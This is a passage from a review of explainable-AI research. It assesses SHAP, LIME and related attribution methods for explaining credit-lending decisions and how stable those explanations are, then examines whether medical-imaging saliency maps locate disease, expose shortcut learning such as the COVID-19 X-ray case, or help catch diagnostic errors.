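- a small neural network with the same 44 inputs
- an XGBoost tree ensemble with 652 inputs
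- a larger neural network with the same 652 inputs

Blattner and colleagues call the logistic regression and the small network simple, and XGBoost and the larger network complex. They compared accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. XGBoost scored 0.871, the larger network 0.860, the logistic regression 0.820 and the small network 0.802. The larger network had only two hidden layers and 30 units, so these results are little evidence about much deeper networks.

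Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for rejection, and the researchers added four versions of the open-source SHAP and LIME software. The companies' scores are published without their names, so a lender can use the study to choose a type of method but not a supplier.

The researchers used each tool to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each of 3,000 rejections, counting any predicted risk above 10% as a rejection. Nobody knew the correct four inputs because the models had learned from real data, so the researchers compared the tools' results with one another and with randomly chosen inputs.

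#### Would the model reject similar people?

The first test is to find other applicants who closely match the rejected person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the rejection, the model should reject the matches too. If it accepts many of them, something else must have affected the decision.

This resembles a sufficiency test, but has the advantage of using real people as matches rather than artificial cases. However, a wrong explanation can still score well. For example, a model might reject an applicant because of the share of her credit limit she has spent, while the tool names her card balance as the reason. People with the same balance will often have spent a similar share, so the model will reject them too.

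#### Does changing the inputs lower the risk?

The second test moves each of the four named inputs in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data, and measures how far the predicted risk falls. It would show that the tool that named the balance was wrong, because changing the balance alone would not affect the output. For a stricter comparison, the researchers also changed the input most closely correlated with each named input, instead of the named input itself. If a tool is accurate, changing the inputs it names should lower the predicted risk more than changing these correlated inputs.

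The table gives average results for three ways of choosing the four inputs. The SHAP rows cover the four tools that chose the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the applicant's risk most.

| Model and method | Matching applicants the model accepted | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Rejected applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
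| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools clearly beat random choice on both tests. They also beat the correlated inputs every time, which is the best evidence in the study that SHAP had found inputs the models used and not just inputs correlated with them. LIME was close to random. Its reasons beat the correlated inputs in only 56% of the comparisons, and on average the predicted risk rose slightly after a change that should have lowered it. The figures for complex models average the network with tree ensembles, so they do not show how well either method did on the network alone.

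The results differ for the logistic regression, where the better method depends on the test. SHAP did better at finding people whom the model would also reject, but LIME's inputs lowered the risk further. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME benefits because its linear approximation suits this kind of model. The second test is also closer to what LIME measures than to what SHAP measures.

#### A small choice that spoiled SHAP

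Two other tools also computed SHAP values but ranked them by absolute size, ignoring whether an input raised or lowered the risk. For these two tools, up to 24% of the matching applicants on the complex models were people the model accepted, compared with at most 6% for the four tools that kept the sign.

Ranking features by absolute SHAP value is wrong for a rejection notice, because it can present a strength as the main reason for refusal even when the SHAP values are correct. In an invented example, an applicant's missed payments add 0.10 to her risk, her debts add 0.08, and her long credit history takes away 0.12. The long history has the largest absolute value, so the notice would list it first, although it counted in her favour. Charts of global importance usually rank features by absolute size too, but this does no harm when the question is which inputs matter overall.

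A lender would also need to know that one of the better tools drew its reasons only from continuous inputs whose effect always runs in the same direction. Such reasons are easy to state, but the tool could never report an input that raises the risk at some levels and lowers it at others, even if that input decided the case.

#### Four reasons out of 652 inputs

A fall of four percentage points is small, about 17% of the standard deviation of predicted risk among the 3,000 rejected applicants. Even the best tool brought only 15% of them below the 10% threshold, though some were so far above it that no modest change could have helped. The test also changed each input without adjusting related ones. For example, it might lower an applicant's average balance but leave the maximum balance just as high.

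The model itself can also be a cause. If it spreads its weight over hundreds of inputs, even the top four may account for little of the decision, so a tool can name them correctly and still leave most of the rejection unexplained. Regulation B requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a rejection, but in such a model no single input may matter enough to count as one.

Grouping related inputs could help. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each of these may contribute little even if late payment as a whole contributes a lot. Lenders already do something similar when they translate inputs into the standard reasons printed on a notice. The researchers could not test that step because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. The results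 therefore cover the inputs behind a notice, not the wording an applicant receives.

#### Do the tools agree?

Two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of their four reasons for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For two LIME tools, the averages were 1.1 and 0.3, respectively. An applicant could therefore get quite different reasons from two good tools applied to the same complex model.

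Blattner and colleagues found that much of the disagreement disappeared when they grouped the inputs by subject, such as loan balance or severe delinquency. For the complex models, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.3 reasons. But it rose more, from 0.3 to 1.5, between the LIME tools, whose reasons had been barely better than random ones. With only 14 subjects, tools will often agree by chance.

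Correlation is a fairer check because the researchers compared it with random pairs of inputs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reasons from two better SHAP tools had an average correlation of 45 on the complex models, compared with 17 for random pairs and 13 for LIME. So when good tools selected different inputs, those inputs often carried similar information.

The study also applied the same type of tool to different models. For the same applicant, SHAP's reasons for XGBoost and for the larger network overlapped by only 30%, even though the two models were about equally accurate. This is not necessarily an error, because two models can reject the same person on different grounds, and each lender has to explain its own model.

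### What would it take to be accepted?

Rejected applicants usually want to know how to get the loan next time, so Blattner and colleagues' second task for the companies was to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within 12 months. Current US law does not require such advice. The researchers told the companies which inputs can change in a year, in which direction, and by how much they usually change.

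Some companies started with the inputs that had the highest SHAP values and tried different changes. Another looked for the group of accepted people that the applicant could most easily come to resemble. Two searched for counterfactuals automatically. The table averages the results across the tools.

| Model | Inputs | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants accepted after the changes | Changes beyond anything seen in the data |
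|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small network | 44 | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 652 | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger network | 652 | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Some results were far from the averages. One tool got the XGBoost model to accept 98% of applicants, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The most successful tool for the larger network got 73% accepted with 538 changes. Both lists are too long for anyone to act on. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone accepted with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year.

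Paying off one card can change dozens of inputs at once, so an applicant may need far fewer actions than the number of inputs suggests. The tools had no information on which inputs change together, so they could not reduce a long list of changes to a short list of actions. An action that improves some inputs can also worsen others and undo the predicted benefit, as when an applicant takes out a personal loan to pay off her cards.

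The reasons given for a rejection were often a poor guide to reversing it. For between a quarter and just over a third of the applicants, depending on the model, the four reasons and the proposed changes had no input in common. The reasons can still be accurate, since a bankruptcy three years ago may be the main reason for a refusal even though the applicant cannot remove it. Two companies also rarely proposed the same changes to the same person, and their proposals had nothing in common in 62% of cases for the logistic regression and 88% for XGBoost.

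The companies also looked for inputs behind racial disparities in the models' decisions. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for a large part of the disparity, but here too, identifying a cause was not enough to remove it. Dropping a few of those inputs did not make the models significantly fairer and made their predictions much worse. The 652 inputs overlap, so the information in a deleted one usually survives in others. Methods that trained a model for accuracy and fairness together offered better compromises.

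### When the model is retrained

Banks retrain their models regularly, and validators would be uneasy if the explanations changed each time. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured how much the explanations change. Using 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, they trained 100 XGBoost models, which are tree ensembles, to predict default in the following month. The models had the same settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy was nearly identical, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

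For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each of 79 inputs over all accounts and ranked the inputs by the total. They compared the 100 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.9775.

That figure is inflated because many of the 79 inputs are rare categories with fixed places at the bottom of the ranking. The input that always came last records whether a customer was eight months behind in April. Only two of the 30,000 accounts were, so it could hardly have mattered in any model. The credit limit came first in 96 of the models and second in the other four.

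The middle of the ranking varied widely across the retrained models. An input recording whether a customer carried a balance over in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The top ranks also varied somewhat. The latest bill was among the first four inputs in 95 of the models and the latest payment in 78, so a validator who reports the four most important inputs would have reported a different list after some retrainings.

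Lin and Wang advise caution about citing an input in a rejection notice if its rank is unstable, but their evidence does not fully support this advice. They ranked inputs across all customers, whereas a notice concerns one person, and an input ranked 30th overall may be the main reason that person was rejected. The rankings may also have differed because the models themselves differed. If the bank's current model rejected someone because of her August balance, that is the actual reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that did not use it. Unstable ranks are better evidence that chance in training can affect which inputs a bank's decisions depend on. A validator may object to that even when every explanation is accurate.

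### When nothing changes except the explanation

Unstable explanations are harder to justify when the model stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same prediction by the same model several times. In one example from German Credit, a small public collection of loan files, a deep network rejected an applicant with high confidence. The first run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons. The second gave none of these, listing savings, the state of the current account and credit history instead.

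The runs differed because the researchers drew a new random sample of background data for each one. Each sample had 100 cases, a number that the software's tutorials often use. They repeated this five times for each applicant and compared every pair of runs. Their models included single decision trees, tree ensembles and two kinds of neural network.

The clearest results concern an FT-Transformer, a deep network for tabular data, on 45,000 records with ten inputs from the public dataset Give Me Some Credit. The most important input differed between the two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On German Credit, which has 988 records and 16 inputs, the leading input was much more stable, keeping first place in about 96% of runs. But in 28% of comparisons there, the top three inputs differed by more than a reference level that the researchers set by randomly disturbing a ranking. On Give Me Some Credit,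 the share was 49%.

The attributions themselves had barely changed. By a measure of their overall size, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the matching reference level. But many inputs had nearly equal attributions, so small changes could reorder them. If four inputs receive 0.031, 0.030, 0.029 and 0.028, an error of 0.002 can put any of them first. The bars in a chart would look almost the same from run to run, but one input would replace another in a notice that lists three reasons. Researchers who report only the change in size will therefore miss the instability that an applicant would notice.

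Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions, where the predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, than for predictions near one half. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several kinds of model showed the opposite pattern.

Hwang and colleagues also tested how much retraining the models changed the explanations. On the small datasets, retraining usually changed them more than a new background sample did, but on the large ones the background sample had the larger effect. A lender with plenty of data might therefore gain more from improving the explanation than from making the model more stable.

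#### Stable and further from the target

One remedy is to choose the background cases more carefully. The "compress then explain" method does this by selecting a small sample that represents the data well. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading input only from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons.

Another remedy replaces the background data with the centres of a few clusters of similar cases. This made the explanations much more consistent from run to run. The researchers also compared these explanations with ones that used all the training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs differed from this reference by more than the set level in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with plain random sampling. A bank that chose its method by stability alone would have picked the clusters. Its explanations would then answer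 a slightly different question, because they would compare the applicant with artificial average customers, and the applicant would not learn this from the bank's notice.

Fixing the random numbers would also make every run identical, but it would only hide the problem, since the fixed sample would be as arbitrary as any other.

Using all the data as background removes this source of variation but would be slow. Even with 100 background cases, one run over 9,000 people in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. That is roughly ten seconds per person, so a lender could feasibly run the explanation five times for each rejected applicant and check whether the reasons stay the same. With hundreds of inputs, it would take far longer. Lenders with tree ensembles can use the exact variant of TreeSHAP instead, though they still have to choose a background.

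Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations vary over several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. This is practical for a validator. An applicant can do little with a distribution, but the lender could use it to decide what to tell her. If two inputs often swap ranks between runs, the lender can give both as reasons or combine them when they describe the same problem.

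### Averaging explanations across models

Some researchers hope to get steadier explanations by combining several. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained three models on each of five datasets, including one of applications for credit secured on a home. The models were a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each case by the most similar cases in the training data. They explained the network with DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, and designed new attribution methods for the other two. They scaled the three explanations to the same length and averaged them.

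To test stability, the researchers moved each case slightly towards a typical case from the data, which kept the altered case realistic. They kept only alterations that left the prediction unchanged and measured how similarly the explanations ranked the inputs before and after. Of the three models, the nearest-neighbour model had the least stable explanations on average. They had chosen DeepLIFT for the network because it behaved more consistently than the alternatives in early trials, which suggests that its explanations are stable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

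The average has a more serious drawback for a lender. Suppose a bank uses the neural network to decide on loans, and the applicant's postcode has an attribution of 0.6 in the network's explanation. The other two models ignore postcodes, so the attribution in their explanations is 0. The average is 0.2, which may be too low for the postcode to appear among the reasons. The averaged explanation, though more stable, would then leave out the reason the bank is legally required to disclose.

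## Do explanations of medical models point to the right evidence?

On chest X-rays, heat maps mark the site of disease less reliably than radiologists do, and a map that marks a reasonable place is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Explanations have been more useful for finding shortcuts. Researchers used them to show that deep networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on image features unrelated to the disease. But those researchers already suspected a shortcut, and explanations are much less effective when nobody knows what to look for.

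### Which explanations medical studies use

*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies that explained a model of real patient data. SHAP appeared in 21 of them, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, and many studies used more than one method. Grad-CAM was most common in imaging, while SHAP and LIME were most common in diagnosis and rehabilitation, where the data are mostly tabular and many of the models are tree ensembles. The review covered only studies that explained their models, so it cannot show how often medical models are explained.

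Three reviews of narrower fields give that share. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered brain scans. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covered photographs of the mouth. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) covered data on exercise, diet, sleep and stress.

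| Review | Studies that explained their model | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI | 40 of 213 (19%) | Most often Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME |
| Mouth photographs, for cancer | 47 of 127 (37%) | Grad-CAM in 31, attention maps in 5, SHAP in 3, LIME in 1 |
| Lifestyle data | 22 of 65 (34%) | SHAP in 21, LIME in 1 |

These shares are not directly comparable. In 75 of the brain-tumour studies, the model's only task was to outline the tumour, so its output was already a map of the image and a heat map would have added less. The lifestyle studies used random forests most often, so many of their explanations describe tree ensembles rather than deep networks.

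Only 40 of the 213 imaging studies on brain tumours and 11 of the 127 on mouth photographs tested their models on outside data. Twenty-seven of the mouth studies used the same public collection of 131 photographs. A network can learn the quirks of such a small collection and still do well on test photographs taken from it. In many papers, a heat map is therefore the main evidence that the network learned to recognise the disease.

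Some authors draw strong conclusions from that evidence. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* applies Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients to a deep network that classifies lung tissue. Both methods highlighted dense tumour cells in the cancerous samples, and the paper concludes "that the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures". But cancerous samples are full of tumour cells, so a map that simply highlighted the busiest parts of an image would highlight them too. Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan (2025), in *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease*, report that researchers in their field also use explanations to validate a model's decisions against known pathology.

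*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, is more careful. It examines a small selection of heat maps and calls the exercise exploratory, because nobody had marked the abnormalities on the X-rays for comparison.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays from Stanford. A separate group of three radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely one set of experts matches another. The researchers tried seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP, on convolutional networks of three designs, combined in groups of 30.

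They scored the heat maps in two ways. Overlap is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area the two cover. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline. A map that contains a whole tumour but covers four times its area has an overlap of 0.25, yet can still count as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, which are often small, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels wide. On two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists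 did.

Accurate networks did not always produce good maps. The networks detected support devices such as tubes and wires very well (AUC 0.969), but the map's hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The comparison used only cases where the network had correctly reported the finding, so wrong diagnoses do not explain the gap.

Saporta and colleagues explain that a poor score is hard to interpret because three different problems can produce the same low overlap. The network may be using something other than the disease, and the map correctly shows this. The network may be using the disease while the map is wrong, which could lead a hospital to reject a good model. Or both the network and the map may be at fault.

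*MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a different kind of X-ray model, describes how a map could score badly even when nothing is wrong with the map or the model. Radiologists who mark an enlarged heart tend to outline the whole heart, but a network may need only the heart's edges to judge its size. An accurate map would then highlight the edges and match the radiologists' marking poorly.

### The best-looking map failed another test

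Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared heat maps with outlines of the diseased area and also tested the model itself. They applied eight explanation methods to two convolutional network designs, using one collection of X-rays for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and another for pneumonia. They treated each pixel of a heat map as a guess about whether disease was there, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 by the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is high when a map covers the diseased area and little else.

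| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' markings, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row gives the scores for a fixed picture of where the disease usually occurs, made without looking at the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than that picture on either collection, so some of these scores mean little. To find where the disease is, a doctor would do better with a network trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

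They also ran the scrambling test. A method passed if its maps of the same patient before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two randomly chosen patients. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the method that agreed best with the experts, failed on both, so its maps kept much of their structure after scrambling had erased everything the network had learned. A hospital that chose its method by showing maps to radiologists could easily have picked XRAI.

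Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both collections, although guided backpropagation had failed the original version of this test on ordinary photographs. The pass mark may explain the difference. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps of two patients can resemble each other closely, and a method's maps then need to change only moderately for it to pass.

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training the same network design twice and comparing the resulting heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.643 and the least repeatable method 0.176, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. This comparison puts the heat maps at a disadvantage, because the outlining networks learned to reproduce the same expert markings and so should agree, whereas two diagnostic networks may use different evidence.

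### When an expert's outline is evidence about the model

Agreement with a doctor's outline measures how plausible a map is, so a map that agrees may still misdescribe the network. *MedicalPatchNet* illustrates this with two hypothetical explanations of a network that looks for fractures. The first highlights the bones, and the second highlights the laterality marker, a letter on the X-ray that indicates the left or right side of the body. A radiologist would prefer the first explanation, but it is wrong if the network relies on the marker.

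Overlap can also be evidence about the model, but only if further evidence ties the map to the network. Arun and colleagues looked for such evidence by comparing maps from trained and untrained networks. On pneumonia, the maps from four methods, including Grad-CAM, matched the experts' boxes better when the network was trained. The images were the same, so the improvement must come from what the network learned. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference. Any overlap in their maps came from the X-ray and the method, and would have been there even if the network had learned nothing about pneumonia.

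Even a map that improves with training may not show what the diagnosis depends on. Testing this requires changing the image and watching the output, as in the deletion and insertion tests. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a similar test on chest X-rays. It keeps the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and tracks the network's score as more of the image is restored. A version of integrated gradients did best, at 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection, although its maps had looked more focused and easier to interpret.

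This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the test, as the paper says, but it is at least as good a reason to be cautious about the focused maps. The test could still unfairly favour a random selection of pixels over Grad-CAM, because scattered pixels give a network a rough view of the whole chest, while one solid patch does not.

Outlines are most informative when researchers have built the images so that only the outlined object is related to the answer. Real X-rays rarely meet that condition, because the patient's position, the machine and the hospital's labels can all be related to the diagnosis.

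### Newer networks and new hospitals

The gap between heat maps and radiologists remains with newer networks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. They compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with some of the Stanford radiologists' outlines. The map's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

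The transformer may have scored low because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's maps of the transformer agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. A hospital that replaces a convolutional network with a transformer may therefore also need a new explanation method, and it cannot assume that earlier tests of the old method still apply.

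Models that read three-dimensional scans are even harder to explain. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heat maps of a 3D convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The network was the baseline for the researchers' new model, so they had little reason to look for a better way to explain it.

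Researchers have also begun asking language models to locate disease in medical images. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests such models against the Stanford outlines for nine findings. But the location is a separate output, so even a perfect answer would not show which part of the image led to the diagnosis.

#### Can a heat map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Hospitals show heat maps beside a diagnosis partly to help doctors notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps reveal such errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps.

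For each reported finding, they divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, the result is 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1.

For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings. When a correct finding from the NIH was compared with a wrong one, this measure was higher for the correct finding 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The network's own confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. The maps were more informative in Hanoi, at 62%, but confidence still did better, at about 69%.

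Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector to NIH data using the model's confidence, with and without heat maps. Adding the maps made no meaningful difference at the NIH and made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest accompanied errors slightly more often after accounting for confidence, so the detector treated them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, they accompanied correct findings more often. The researchers think much of this reversal came from the different mix of diseases at the two sites.

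In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most centred on the chest lowered it only to 50.3%.

The structure of the convolutional network helps to explain why. Its last step averages a 10 by 10 grid of values for each disease and adds a constant to get the score. The Grad-CAM map is that same grid with the negative values removed, so a doctor who looks at the map for a second opinion is seeing the same score spread over the image. A confident mistake comes from high values somewhere in the grid, usually in the chest, as with a correct finding.

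This also means that Grad-CAM describes the last step of such a network almost exactly, apart from the missing negative values. It does not show what each cell of the grid responded to. By the last layer, a cell can depend on a large part of the X-ray, so a bright cell over the lung does not prove that the evidence was in the lung.

Chapagai and colleagues used a crude measure that would score a map centred on the wrong lung as highly as one centred on the tumour. A finer measure might catch more errors, but someone would have to mark the disease on each new X-ray, and a hospital with those markings would already know the diagnosis. The study shows what information the maps contain, but it did not test how doctors use them.

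### The COVID-19 shortcut

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported deep networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks had learned something other than signs of the disease. There were few X-rays of the new disease, and researchers had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, a network can get every answer right by recognizing the source. Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), calls this "worst-case confounding".

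The team built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies and varied it slightly to allow for chance in training. They audited hundreds of models in all, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models performed worse on new collections of X-rays, and the team used explanation methods to find out why. Aravindkumar and colleagues list text labels and laterality markers among the signals that the networks used in place of signs of lung disease.

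This is a success for explanations, because the fall in performance showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. Different machines or sicker patients could have caused it, and a developer who knew only the figures might have collected more images from the same flawed sources. A heat map that highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray gives the developer a specific possible cause to test.

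A heat map can highlight a marker that the network does not use, so developers still have to test a suspected shortcut. They can copy the marker from a COVID-19 image onto a healthy person's X-ray and see whether the COVID-19 score rises. They should also copy a marker from one healthy image to another, since the pasting itself might change the score. If the network uses the marker, removing it from COVID-19 images should lower their scores. To learn how much the shortcut matters overall, developers can test the network on positive and negative images from the same hospital and machine, so that the source of an image no longer indicates the diagnosis.

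Such a result can also mislead people who stop at the first shortcut they find. A network that recognizes a collection by its markers can probably also recognize it by image contrast or how patients are positioned. Covering the markers would then make the heat maps look better without fixing the network.

These models probably did little harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts that Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients.

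Researchers have found similar shortcuts elsewhere in medicine. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe networks that predicted pneumonia from a hospital's metal markers, and others that predicted melanoma from rulers in photographs of skin. Another study found that networks could classify lung cancers by staining patterns unrelated to the tumour.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Markers and rulers are easy to recognize as shortcuts when a heat map highlights them, because each is a small object in one place that obviously has nothing to do with disease. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reason to expect a shortcut before they made any heat maps.

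In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a network's reliance on an artefact to someone who does not know what the artefact is. They planted artefacts in training images to produce deep networks that demonstrably relied on them. The methods they tested, which included attributions, were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact in networks that did not rely on it.

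Heat maps are poor at revealing shortcuts of this kind because they show only where the evidence is. If a scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter, every part of the image, including the lungs, contains evidence of which scanner was used. A network that identifies the scanner from the brightness of the lungs would produce a heat map centred on the lungs, which would look right to a radiologist.

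Explanations can also raise false alarms by highlighting features the network ignores. A team that investigates every odd highlight will spend much of its time on such features, but it may miss a real shortcut if it dismisses odd highlights as noise. The team can check by altering the highlighted feature and rerunning the network, but only if someone has guessed what the feature is.

Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps changed when the models were moved to a new hospital. For five of six findings, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH, but the transformer's maps were more concentrated overall. A change in the maps can therefore alert a hospital that its images differ from the training images, but it does not show whether the diagnoses have become less reliable.

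### Explanations of patient records

Patient records have no equivalent of the outline a radiologist can draw on a scan, so researchers usually compare a SHAP ranking with what doctors already know. In the diagnostic studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, most evaluation measured the model's accuracy. The studies that assessed explanations at all mostly relied on descriptions, single cases or comments from a few clinicians.

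Much of this work also concerns tree ensembles. A deep network that takes several days of a patient's measurements as input is harder to explain, because many of those measurements carry nearly the same information. This morning's heart rate, for example, is usually close to last night's. An attribution method may divide importance among similar measurements or assign it all to one, and either result can look medically sensible.

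Medical records describe what doctors did as well as how the patient was. Suppose a network predicts kidney failure, and SHAP gives the most credit to a blood test for kidney function. A doctor would find this reasonable, but the network may be responding mostly to a doctor's decision to order the test, which doctors do when they are already worried, rather than to the result. A chart of important features may show the order and the result under the same name.

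An analyst can separate the effect of a test's result from the effect of its being ordered by first changing the result while leaving the order in place, then removing the order as well. If only the removal lowers the predicted risk, the network is relying on the order, which reflects what the doctors already suspected. Such a network may predict well on the hospital's past records but be of little use as an early warning, and it may fail at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

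Studies of lifestyle data can lead to a similar mistake. Estrella and colleagues report that exercise, diet, sleep and stress consistently ranked among the top features in studies that explained their models, and suggest that explanations could support personalized interventions if the data are accurate. Even with accurate data, a high SHAP value for sleep can mean that poor sleep helps predict an illness that is already disturbing the patient's sleep, in which case sleeping more would not prevent the illness.

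### Should hospitals require explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommended thoroughly testing models instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

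DeGrave and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the COVID-19 networks. They wanted explainable AI to be required before hospitals use such models, because testing a model on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognizes portable X-rays will appear to detect serious illness wherever anyone tests it.

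The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different users. A team auditing a model can study thousands of heat maps, form a suspicion and test it by altering images, but a doctor with one patient and one heat map can't. The results from Chapagai and colleagues support Ghassemi's position on individual patients, since the maps added nothing useful beyond the network's confidence. The COVID-19 case supports using explanations in audits.

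The evidence does not support requiring a heat map for every model, because a developer could supply maps that look right while the model still relies on a shortcut. A requirement to show that the diagnosis stays the same when the markers, the machine or the hospital changes would be harder to meet with a heat map. It would also catch models that rely on whether an X-ray was portable, a shortcut that outside testing misses.

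Some failures at a new hospital also have a simpler remedy than an explanation, which is to reset the model's cut-off score. At Stanford, the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues detected less than 1% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with oedema above patients without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. The cut-off chosen at the NIH was wrong for Stanford, and the researchers recommend resetting it with labelled local cases before anyone relies on the model.

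## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

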